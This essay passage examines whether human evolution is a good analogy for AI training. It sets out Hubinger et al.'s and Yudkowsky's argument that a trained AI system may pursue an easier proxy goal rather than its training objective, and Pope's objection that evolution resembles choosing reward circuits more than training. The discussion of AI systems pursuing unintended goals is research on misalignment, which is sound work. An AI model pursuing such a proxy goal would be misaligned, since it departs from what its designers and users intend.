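Some writers on AI safety see the gap between human goals and fitness as a warning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares evolution to a training process and humans to the system it produces. Selection for fitness produced people who plan and pursue goals, but their goals are things like avoiding pain rather than fitness itself. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would need a long calculation to see why a stubbed toe is bad, while a baby that dislikes pain knows at once. A trained AI system might likewise pursue something that is easier to compute than its training objective and usually correlates with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) also uses the human example to argue that even hard training on an exact objective does not by itself produce a system that keeps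 pursuing that objective in new conditions.

Critics reply that this is a comparison between the wrong processes. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that evolution selected genomes, which set up the brain's reward circuits and learning rules, and that people acquire their behaviour and values by learning during their lives. AI training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a system's behaviour, so Pope considers it more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. On this view, modern humans learn in the modern world from birth, with much the same reward circuits as their ancestors, rather than learning in the ancestral world and then moving to the modern one. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour is like the difference between two training runs, so it is poor evidence of how a single trained system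 would behave in new conditions.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulations have the structure Pope describes. Newborns start with inherited reward weights and a random policy, so selection affects their behaviour only through what they later learn. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* draws a related contrast between selection, which keeps random variations that survive, and learning from an error signal.

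Pope's objection weakens the inference from evolution to AI training, but it does not show that trained systems will pursue their training objectives. Human evolution still shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, though it does not show how often AI training would do this. The analogy is closer when an outer search chooses an AI system's reward function, because the agent then learns from a reward that may differ from the designer's measure of success. For systems trained directly on an objective, a more relevant comparison is between people's values and the reward signals in their own brains. These can also differ, as when someone refuses to try a drug because they expect to enjoy it too much.
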